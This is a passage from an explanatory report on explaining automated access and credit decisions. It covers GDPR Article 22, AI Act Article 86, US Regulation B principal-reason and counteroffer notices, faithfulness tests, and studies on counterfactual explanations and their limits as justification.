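State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations of this kind. They designed the study before the judgment, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire in which they took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser, and the researchers then held six interviews of about half an hour each.

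The imaginary bank used a model trained on German credit data and refused customers whose predicted risk was too high. The model was right about 81.5% of the time. Each participant assessed explanations of two refusals, one where the customer really was a bad risk and one where the model was wrong. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the features that most influenced the model's predictions overall. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table with two counterfactuals from DiCE, or two rules from a method called LORE. One rule gave conditions that led to the refusal, and the other gave conditions that would have led to approval.

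None of the explanations satisfied the experts, who mostly found them hard to understand and incomplete. The overall chart did badly because it contained nothing about the customer. The six people who assessed the counterfactuals liked the detail about individual features, and a small majority thought a customer could use the explanation to contest the decision. But they did not think it would help a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One participant wrote that the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but found it hard to imagine how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

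The experts wanted to know how the method chose these counterfactuals from all the possible ones. With LORE, they could not tell how changes other than the suggested one would affect the outcome. Several wanted plain text alongside the charts and tables. In the interviews, two participants argued strongly for a justification, which would give the reasons for the decision and not only describe how the model reached its result.

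Whether the model had been right about the customer made no noticeable difference to the experts. A counterfactual can't reveal that a prediction is wrong, because it describes what the model would have done with other data, and wrong predictions have counterfactuals too.

In the questionnaire, nobody saw a conflict between these explanations and the bank's own interests, but some interview participants did, and reverse engineering came up as a risk. The sample was very small, with only four people judging LORE, and the study assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful. It shows what some lawyers look for in an explanation rather than what a court would accept. Still, the experts and the Court of Justice apply much the same test, which is whether the person can use the explanation to exercise their rights.

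### When a refusal of access falls under these rules

That test applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22, and many refusals do not. Recital 71 gives two examples that do, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement. The Court of Justice did not examine whether the refusal in CK's case, over a phone contract for €10 a month, was serious enough to qualify. Its answers apply "in the case of automated decision-making" and assume that the case involves a decision of that kind. The case might suggest that the threshold is low, but it does not settle the question.

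Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals from decisions about them, so it does not cover the many access requests that come from organisations. The language-model controller described earlier, for example, denied a salary table to the marketing department, and a market operator that asks a household's data box for meter readings is usually a company. A neighbour who asks for them is an individual, and the box may well be profiling her when it scores her track record, because the GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating someone's reliability or behaviour. But it would be hard to argue that being refused a day of someone else's electricity data affects her as much as being refused credit.

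The same refusal can matter much more to one person than to another. A nurse who can't open one patient's record can usually ask a colleague or an administrator. If the hospital's system locked her out of every record for weeks and she couldn't work, the effect would be much closer to the recruitment example. Losing access to an online service may be a nuisance for one customer and deprive another of their income. It makes sense to judge a refusal by its effect on the person rather than by the type of system that issued it.

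This reasoning extends to modified offers. Article 22 covers decisions without treating refusals separately, and a smaller loan or a higher interest rate changes the terms of a contract. A lender that modifies offers instead of refusing applicants therefore still has a duty to explain. An acceptance can also qualify, although few people will want to contest one. Most of the experts in the study thought people should get the same information whether the outcome was good or bad for them.

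An automated guard's decision can also affect the person whose data someone else requests. Releasing a patient's records, for example, may affect the patient far more than a refusal would have affected the requester. The release is arguably a decision about the patient as well, but the wording of Article 22 fits this case less well. Either way, the patient keeps the ordinary right of access under Article 15, including the right to know who has received the data.

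### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 doesn't apply if a human really makes the decision, even if they rely heavily on a model. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. Stanciu (2025), in a German conference presentation, sets out its conditions. The organisation using the AI system (the deployer) must have based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

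Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine access to essential public benefits. It does not include ordinary systems for controlling access to files. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source of that right for fully automated credit decisions. A counterfactual alone seems a poor fit for Article 86, because it leaves out what the system contributed and what the human did.

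It is unclear whether people can already use the right in Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules on the high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. Read literally, the timetable means that Article 86 has applied since that date.

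The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can yet invoke the right to an explanation in Article 86. The opposing argument is that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system on them is also postponed until December 2027, so even if the right does apply, many people won't know they have it.

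### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package that would simplify EU rules on data. Article 22 currently works as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal would move away from this structure. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change.

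The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The current Article 22 applies until both sides agree on a final text and it takes effect.

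## Principal reasons and counteroffers in US credit law

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, to require US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now sets out the details in Regulation B and an official commentary. These rules are narrower than the GDPR because they cover only credit, but they are much more specific about what an explanation must contain and deal separately with modified offers.

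Congress had two aims in requiring lenders to give reasons, according to the Senate report quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. It expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted rejected applicants to learn why their credit fell short, such as "their short residence in the area" or a recent change of job.

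### Who gets a notice, and when

A lender must give reasons when it takes "adverse action". The Act, part of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, defines this as denying or revoking credit, changing the terms of existing credit, or refusing to lend roughly the amount requested on roughly the terms requested. It doesn't include refusing more credit to a borrower in default, or refusing credit that would take a borrower over an established limit.

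The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the decision is adverse, the notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must provide the reasons within 30 days of receiving the request. Either way, applicants learn that they are entitled to reasons, whereas people using the GDPR's right of access have to know to ask.

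Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these rules also cover companies that apply for credit and decisions made by people. Companies with revenues above $1 million get reasons only if they request them in writing. If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed in the applicant's record.

A lender can sometimes avoid the duty to give notice by the way it answers an enquiry. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, whether an enquiry becomes an application depends on how the lender responds, whatever the consumer asked. Suppose someone asks whether they would qualify for a mortgage. If the lender evaluates their finances and tells them what they could borrow under its programmes, this may count as answering an enquiry, which requires no notice. If it says it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, it has denied an application.

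### What the notice must contain

The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal reasons for its decision. It is not enough to tell applicants that they did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. A lender that scores the age of an applicant's car must name "age of automobile" if this was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender may not leave out any principal reason, so if it automatically refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy.

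Several of the rules stop lenders from giving a convenient reason in place of the real one. A lender that had enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as its reason. Lenders also can't just tick the nearest item on a standard form. In the example reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it didn't use.

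If a lender combines a scoring model with human judgment, the reasons for a denial must come from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the model but fails the human review must get reasons from the review, even if the model considered the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages.

Lenders must also give their own reasons when they rely on a credit agency. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires them to disclose the credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it, but these factors don't replace the reasons for the lender's decision. The sample letters state that the agency played no part in the decision and can't explain it. In the EU, by contrast, an agency's score can itself be the automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

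The commentary is less strict about how much a lender must reveal. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. This is hard to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs, because the lender must give every principal reason but has no definition of which reasons are principal.

The lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The Senate report's aim was for applicants to learn that their residence was short, so the commentary requires less than Congress seems to have intended. Most people will guess correctly that their residence was too short, but they might not guess whether they had too many or too few credit cards.

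### Choosing the reasons

In a scoring system, many factors can each lower an applicant's score a little, so the lender needs a method for deciding which were the principal ones. The commentary describes two methods, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average. The first uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. A lender may use another method if it produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

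In the credit version of the toy rule, approval requires 2*a* − *b* ≥ 10, where *a* is income and *b* is the amount requested. Suppose applicants at the passing mark average 8 on income and 6 on the amount. They get 16 points for income and lose 6 for the amount, which leaves 10. The rejected applicant at (5, 6) gets 10 points for income and also loses 6 for the amount. The shortfall is 6 points on income and zero on the amount, so the notice gives income as the reason.

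The second method can give the opposite result. Suppose all applicants average 5 on income and 3 on the amount, as in the earlier SHAP example.

| Comparison group | Average (*a*, *b*) | Points short on income | Points short on amount | Reason in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at the passing mark | (8, 6) | 6 | 0 | income |
| All applicants | (5, 3) | 0 | 3 | amount requested |

The commentary accepts both methods, so the lender could send either notice. But the second notice would be poor advice, because the rule does not allow a loan of any size at this income. The first comparison is better for an applicant who wants to know why they did not pass, because it compares them with people who did.

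The counterfactual "an income score of 8 would have been enough" gives the direction and size of the change, and guarantees approval if the amount stays at 6. The notice that names income need contain only the word "income", so the applicant does not learn whether a small raise, or any raise at all, would have been enough. But the notice does identify income as a main cause of the refusal, which the counterfactual does not.

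The difference matters for the applicant described earlier, who lost far more points for a bankruptcy than for a slightly low income. A counterfactual could mention only income, but a US notice that did so would break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. A true counterfactual therefore can't always replace the notice, although a lender could add one to it. US law gives lenders less freedom than the GDPR to give a true but flattering explanation, but it lets them keep every number in the formula private.

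### The comparison group in a real model

The comparison group also has an effect outside the toy rule. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records, trained a model made of many decision trees, and set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then compared refused applicants with those who had only just passed.

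One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency, meaning a badly overdue payment, and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Delinquency contributed most to the gap between the applicant's score and those of a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. With the same record and model, revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison group was people who had narrowly passed and had more similar payment histories, because they used only 27% of their available credit on average.

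Both groups consist of applicants near the passing mark, so even the better of the commentary's two methods does not settle this choice. The lender must also state the result in words. A large contribution from revolving credit could reflect a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, and Sudjianto and Burakov note that their calculation does not show which of these to name.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

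An auditor checking these notices would need a test of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the decision rule did with a given input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common tests can rank the same explanations in different orders.

Their proof uses a small model with four features, each present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each list a different pair of features as the most important.

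| Features named | Score with only these features | Score without these features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

The sufficiency test keeps only the named features and measures how much of the score remains, so naming features 2 and 3 does best. The comprehensiveness test removes the named features and measures how far the score falls, so naming features 3 and 4 does best. The infidelity test measures how well an explanation's feature weights predict the effect of changing the features. In this example, the explanation with weights of 12, 3, 2 and 1 does best on that test, and its top two features are 1 and 2.

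Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these tests is simply a bad measurement of faithfulness. A list of features can mean that the outcome depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, so someone must decide which meaning a notice has before testing it. Shanklin and colleagues suggest basing this decision on the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

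They apply this to a procedure that Sudjianto and other researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed in 2022. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure first groups related inputs into factors that make sense to an applicant, such as credit history. It then calculates how much each factor contributes to the gap in predicted risk between the refused applicant and an approved reference profile. It changes the factors one by one from the reference values to the applicant's values, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. The factors with the largest shares of the gap become the reasons.

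For a rule that only adds up points, this gives the same result as the commentary's first method if the reference profile is the average applicant at the passing mark. With (8, 6) as the reference, the toy rule again assigns 6 points to income and none to the amount. The result still depends on the reference, and Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for choosing one close to the passing mark. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, the commentary's first method uses the same comparison, and applicants want to know where they fell short of qualifying. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

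Their other criticism concerns factors that matter only in combination. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons would therefore name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the applicant's credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the recorded credit use was wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

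Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one achieves nothing, so the ranking would give neither factor any weight. A counterfactual can handle both cases by changing credit use alone in the first and both factors in the second, but it might never mention the delinquency.

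Shanklin and colleagues do not say how lenders should treat such combinations. Their constructed examples show that, although lenders must disclose the principal reasons accurately, the regulation does not settle what makes a reason principal when a model has interactions. The examples do not show how often real notices are wrong.

### Counteroffers

A counteroffer might be a mortgage with a larger down payment or a car loan with a shorter term. Under the Act's definition, refusing the terms the applicant requested is adverse action. Regulation B makes an exception if the applicant uses or expressly accepts the credit offered (Lexaris, *§ 1002.2 Definitions*). Whether the lender must give reasons can therefore depend on how the applicant responds to the counteroffer.

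The lender must send the counteroffer within 30 days of receiving the completed application. If the applicant accepts, the lender has taken no adverse action and Regulation B doesn't require it to give reasons. If the applicant declines or doesn't reply, the lender must send an adverse action notice within 90 days of the counteroffer, though the offer doesn't have to stay open that long.

The lender can avoid this second deadline by sending the reasons and the counteroffer together within the first 30 days. The CFPB's sample letter for this purpose gives the reasons for refusing the requested terms, then the terms on offer. If the applicant turns down the offer, the lender doesn't have to send anything more.

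Under the toy rule, an applicant at (7, 8) asks for 8 and gets an offer of 4. Compared with the average of (8, 6) at the passing mark, they are 2 points short on each of income and the amount. A combined notice would make the offer and name both factors. A lender that kept the two notices separate would first send only the offer, and would never have to send the reasons if the applicant accepted it.

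Suppose the lender recorded an applicant's income score as 7 when it should have been 9, and the correct score would have earned the full 8. An applicant who needs money quickly may accept the counteroffer of 4 and never learn that income was a reason, and so never check the score. The people least able to turn down a poor offer are then the least likely to get an explanation. The GDPR's right to an explanation, where it applies, does not depend on whether the person accepts the result.

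The combined notice is still the most developed legal model for explaining a modified offer. In it, the lender has to explain why it made this offer instead of approving the loan requested. Regulation B does not require the lender to explain why it did not make a better offer, or why it made no counteroffer at all. For example, the lender does not have to tell the applicant at (5, 6) that an income score of 6 would have brought an offer of 2.

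### Recent changes

Older accounts of this law often rely on two CFPB circulars. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons as other lenders. Circular 2023-03 covered how to use the sample forms properly. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents in its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

The withdrawal removed the agency's published view of how the rules apply to complex models, but left the rules in place. Regulation B has no exemption for models that are hard to explain, and its commentary still requires creditors to give the actual reasons. The warning against ticking the nearest item on a form also remains, because it is in the regulation's appendix.

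The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, and its *12 CFR Part 1002* page lists three changes. The regulation no longer recognises disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral practice because it disproportionately harms a protected group. The rule against discouraging applicants is narrower, and lenders face new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

These changes do not affect the duty to give reasons. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the amendments, lists adverse action notices among the parts that are unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the amendments. Disparate-impact claims for mortgages are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws also allow disparate-impact claims.

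A separate May 2026 rule removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report to regulators about small business loans. Applicants still have a right to those reasons.

### Outside credit

The Act defines credit as a right to defer payment, either of a debt or for property or services. Regulation B applies this definition to both business and personal borrowing, even if the lender charges no interest. But a request to open a file or use a dataset involves no deferred payment, so the Act does not apply. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers some decisions about jobs and insurance, but not ordinary access control. The credit rules can still serve as a model for access decisions.

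Parts of that model would transfer easily. Telling a user only that they have "insufficient privileges" is about as uninformative as telling a borrower that they failed the lender's internal standards, an explanation that US law treats as inadequate. The controller that approved a request for patient data with a time limit and logging could follow the combined notice by explaining why it refused unrestricted access and stating the conditions.

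US credit law lets a notice name a factor without saying whether it was too high or too low, which would work badly outside credit. In the toy access policy, for example, the human resources manager was refused because her clearance was too high. If a notice gave only "clearance" as the reason, she would probably conclude that hers was too low and apply for a higher one, which would not get her access either.

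## Whether a true counterfactual justifies a decision

Suppose the human resources manager learned from the system that a lower clearance would have got her access. The counterfactual would be true, but she still wouldn't know why the policy admits managers with low clearance and refuses those with medium. The counterfactual would be the same whether the rule was deliberate, perhaps to keep people with wider access out of a system meant for routine work, or the result of a typing error.

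An explanation can report what the rule would have done with a different request, give the decision-maker's reason, or show that the reason is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates the last two. A motivating reason is something a person believes favours an action and is guided by in acting. A normative reason does favour the action, roughly as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge. If a lender refuses an applicant for having moved house recently, the move is the lender's motivating reason. Whether it is also a normative reason depends on facts such as whether recent movers repay less often.

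Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues apply a similar distinction to software in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026). According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), they take an explanation to describe how a decision came about and a justification to give reasons that make it acceptable.

A counterfactual describes what the rule would have done. It may also include the decision-maker's reason, but it doesn't have to. The applicant who lost 60 points for a bankruptcy, for example, heard only about a slightly low income. Barocas and colleagues think that the principal reasons in a US credit notice are more like a justification, because they list what counted against the applicant, while counterfactuals serve as guidance. But a principal reason can be accurate and still be a bad reason for the decision.

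### Two groups with different thresholds

Suppose the toy rule secretly requires 2*a* − *b* ≥ 10 from one group of requesters but only 8 from another, and calculates modified offers from the same thresholds. A member of the first group makes a request at (5, 6), and the system rejects it. The owner truthfully explains that an *a* of 8 would have been enough. A member of the second group with the same scores would have needed an *a* of only 7. Neither could discover the unequal treatment without comparing their explanations.

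The higher threshold is probably indefensible if the groups are two nationalities, but it is sensible if the first group consists of requesters who have previously broken the conditions of a release. The explanation is worded identically in both cases, so it can't justify the decision.

A counterfactual that changed only the group might expose the difference, but this depends on the foil.

| Request (*a*, *b*) | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 8 |
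|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | reject | offer 2 |
| (7, 6) | offer 4 | accept |
| (7, 8) | offer 4 | offer 6 |

At (5, 6), the system would not accept the request from a member of either group. The owner could therefore say truthfully that group membership made no difference to whether the system accepted it. But if the requester had belonged to the other group, the system would have made an offer of 2 instead of rejecting the request.

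Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar problem in hiring. An applicant might still have been refused an interview if only her race or only her gender had been different, but would have got one as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore means checking changes to every combination of suspect features. The number of combinations grows exponentially, reaching 1,023 with ten yes-or-no features.

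A single counterfactual can still count heavily against a decision. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. The extra year is the smaller change, so a standard method would report only that. They argue that Kenji should be able to demand a review because of the counterfactual about race, since the employer may not use race.

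### Whether a way to succeed is enough

A more modest defence of counterfactuals is that a refusal is easier to accept if the person can do something about it, and a counterfactual gives them a condition to meet. Huang and Grote cite a related argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that people can plan their lives only if the rules around them are regular, understandable and open to correction. This defence wouldn't excuse the two thresholds, since one group would have to do more for the same result. But the defence has some force where a rule treats everyone alike, provided that the advice works.

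Barocas and colleagues argue that whether a true counterfactual justifies a decision depends on four assumptions, which also apply to principal reasons. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant that $5,000 more income would have been enough. That explanation assumes her length of employment stays the same, but it would change by the time she earned more. If she changes jobs to earn the $5,000, her length of employment drops and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, her length of employment grows, and a smaller raise might be enough.

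Another assumption is that past data can put different features on one scale, which is doubtful if two lenders with the same rule can give different advice. The explanation also has to ignore how its advice would affect the rest of the person's life. Someone advised to stay longer in their job might turn down a new one with better health insurance. A higher income helps with much besides credit, so it may be worth pursuing even if another change would secure the loan sooner.

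The last assumption is that the rule is stable and that going further in the suggested direction never hurts the applicant. Even under a model that the lender never retrains, applicants with two to four years in a job might fare better than those with five or more. An applicant who took "longer employment" as advice could then stay in a job past the range that helps.

An owner can address much of this. It can build the model so that a higher income never makes the decision worse, leave out changes that nobody can make, offer several routes to acceptance, and honour the counterfactuals it has given. A requester who raises *a* to 8 while *b* stays at 6 then gets the data, whatever scale the owner used to choose that route.

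Choosing a good route for a particular person is harder. To respect her choices, a lender would have to intrude on her private life by learning about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. Letting her explore the options herself avoids the intrusion but reveals more of the rule. They propose that owners should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that lawmakers should consider requiring owners to act in the recipient's interest, as lawyers must for their clients.

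### An experiment with recourse advice

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested how people use such advice when something outside the data matters. They ran three online experiments and analysed results from 100, 100 and 102 participants. Each participant played a career counsellor helping students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. A student's CV showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses, each worth one star, over three semesters. The aim was to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the student could barely afford the rent. Participants earned a bonus for each successful application, and a larger one if it took fewer semesters.

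A hidden formula decided the applications by weighting the four skills. For each refusal in the first experiment, participants saw either a counterfactual, which showed the nearest CV that the employer would have accepted, or reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. The course timetable also varied. The student could follow the counterfactual in two semesters under some timetables but needed three under others, even though a different set of courses would have worked in two. Neither the formula nor the explanations took the timetable into account.

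The second experiment compared reason codes with a bar chart of the skills' relative importance, and the third compared them with a pair of counterfactuals. In each cell below, the figure for reason codes comes second. The semester figures are averages for successful applications, so 2 is the best possible result and 3 the worst.

| Explanation compared with reason codes | Applications accepted | Semesters, advice fits timetable | Semesters, advice doesn't fit |
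|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not significantly improve the chance of acceptance. It saved a little time when it suited the timetable, but most people followed it even when it didn't, and the student then lost almost half a semester compared with reason codes. Two counterfactuals clearly improved the acceptance rate, which supports offering several routes. They also saved time when one of the two suited the timetable (2.13 semesters against 2.34), but the student lost even more time when neither did.

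In each experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative explanation over reason codes. In the first experiment, those who preferred counterfactuals liked having exact numbers. People's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it serves them well, and even weaker evidence that the decision was right.

Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward timetables so that only one of the seven successful sets of courses took two semesters. Their results show that counterfactuals can mislead people in this way, but not how often. The students were imaginary and the formula was simple. The reason codes also ranked the skills and made clear that the student should improve them, whereas a US credit notice need not give the order or direction of its reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that such notices would do better than counterfactuals.

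### When the owner chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers owners who would rather not help, whereas the owner discussed so far might only have lacked information. It contrasts cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, with adversarial ones, such as an applicant disputing a refusal. In a dispute, the lender has an incentive to choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

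They argue that it can do this without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, only facts such as how far a case lies from the decision boundary in each direction, and different methods report different facts. In German credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

The owner can also affect which counterfactuals exist by choosing the model. When Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant using one kind of model, fewer than half also worked for another kind. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had none. The two models were about equally accurate. An owner could therefore pick a model for which no single-feature counterfactual exists. Bordt and colleagues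 conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the owner's explanations and test the system's decisions directly.

This is a strong argument against treating a chosen explanation as the reason for a decision. It is weaker against using a counterfactual for a narrower purpose. Because the counterfactual is true no matter why the owner chose it, a person can still use it to discover that the owner has false data, or can meet the stated condition if the owner will honour it.

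In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too much debt for her income. If the bank tells her that a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure would have been enough, and she calculates that hers is already below it, she knows that the record or the calculation is wrong. The explanation helps her win the dispute even though the bank chose it. But if the bank had chosen a counterfactual about a smaller loan, she might never have found the mistake. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply show her the data it holds and ask her to check them.

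Another way to answer Bordt and colleagues is to let the person choose the counterfactuals. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of questions to the model, with a case worker to help them work out what to ask. Kenji could then ask directly about race. The number is limited because unlimited questions could reveal the model.

A true counterfactual might not settle a dispute over a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines the common intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. That intuition is sometimes wrong, since a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old. Where it is right, a counterfactual close to a refused applicant proves that the model is wrong about at least one of the two cases, but the error could be the hypothetical acceptance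 rather than the actual refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an owner to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- **False data**, if the correct data would have changed the outcome.
- **Relevant facts that the model left out**, such as drafts and a version history from a student accused of cheating.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** If 30 out of 100 such models would have accepted an applicant, then at least 30 are wrong about that person whichever answer is correct, and the owner may have no good reason to think its own model is not among them.

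A counterfactual can help with false data, but it does not provide the other two.

Bordt and colleagues accept that these explanations can be useful where interests align, as they largely do between a household and the data box that protects its meter readings. They also expect much of their criticism not to apply to simple models that people can read directly, although they know of no research that tests this in disputes. The toy rule suggests that simplicity would help only partly, because its one line of arithmetic still gave three different nearest counterfactuals for the same request.

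### Why this offer and not another

A modified offer needs a justification for what the owner granted as well as for what it withheld. The requester at (7, 8) asks for 8, gets an offer of 4, and learns that they would have got all 8 with *a* = 9. This explains what full acceptance would have required, but not why the owner offered 4.

At least three rules for the size of the offer would give the same result and the same counterfactual. The owner might offer 2*a* − 10 (the toy rule), half of what the requester asked for, or a standard package of 4 to everyone who falls short.

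Each rule would need a different defence. For the toy rule, the owner would have to show that the requester's safeguards are adequate for data with a sensitivity of 4 but no higher. Halving would be hard to defend, because it rewards people for asking for more than they need. A standard package might be easy to run, but that benefits the owner without protecting anyone.

Another counterfactual would help tell these rules apart. If *a* were 8, the toy rule would offer 6, while the other two would still offer 4. But the requester would then know only how the owner calculated the offer, and could still ask why that calculation was reasonable.

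The owner also chose what kind of change to make. It could have released the full dataset for a day, allowed access only under supervision, or removed the names. A researcher who needs every record for an hour might much prefer one of these. To justify a modified offer, the owner therefore has to compare it with the alternatives, particularly any that would have given the requester more at no greater risk.

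If the owner attaches conditions instead, each condition needs its own purpose. When the language-model controller released patient data for an urgent fix, the time limit made sense because the need would end with the fix, and logging would let someone check what the engineer had opened. A counterfactual about the original request would not give either reason.

### What a justification would have to add

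*Record Sufficiency* uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments to set out what a decision record should contain. In that account, data support a claim, a warrant permits the step from the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. For the rejected request, the data are the scores (5, 6), the claim is that the system should reject the request, and the warrant is the rule. The counterfactual adds another consequence of the rule but no backing for the rule.

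The backing would begin with the purpose of each factor. The owner might score safeguards because poorly protected data leak more often. The owner would then need evidence that the score serves this purpose, such as records showing that past requesters with higher scores had fewer leaks. It would also have to defend the threshold of 10 and the weights, which let one extra point of safeguards make up for two points of sensitivity. An owner with a different threshold for each of two groups would have to explain the difference, so an honest justification would reveal the unequal treatment that the counterfactual hid.

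Evidence is necessary because a factor can have a legitimate purpose and fail to serve it. Huang and Grote cite research on systems that used health costs to measure health needs, and on the use of a school's past results to predict an individual pupil's grades. They also discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests for low-skill service jobs. The fact that a better test result would have got him an interview was important to his case but not sufficient. He also needed to show that his illness explained the result and had little bearing on the work. Reports from his previous jobs indicated that his illness had not affected his performance.

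A reason can also be good in general and wrong for one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the factor is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has given him too much iron. Evidence that the model is right 95% of the time supports using it, but he has a specific reason to think he is in the other 5%.

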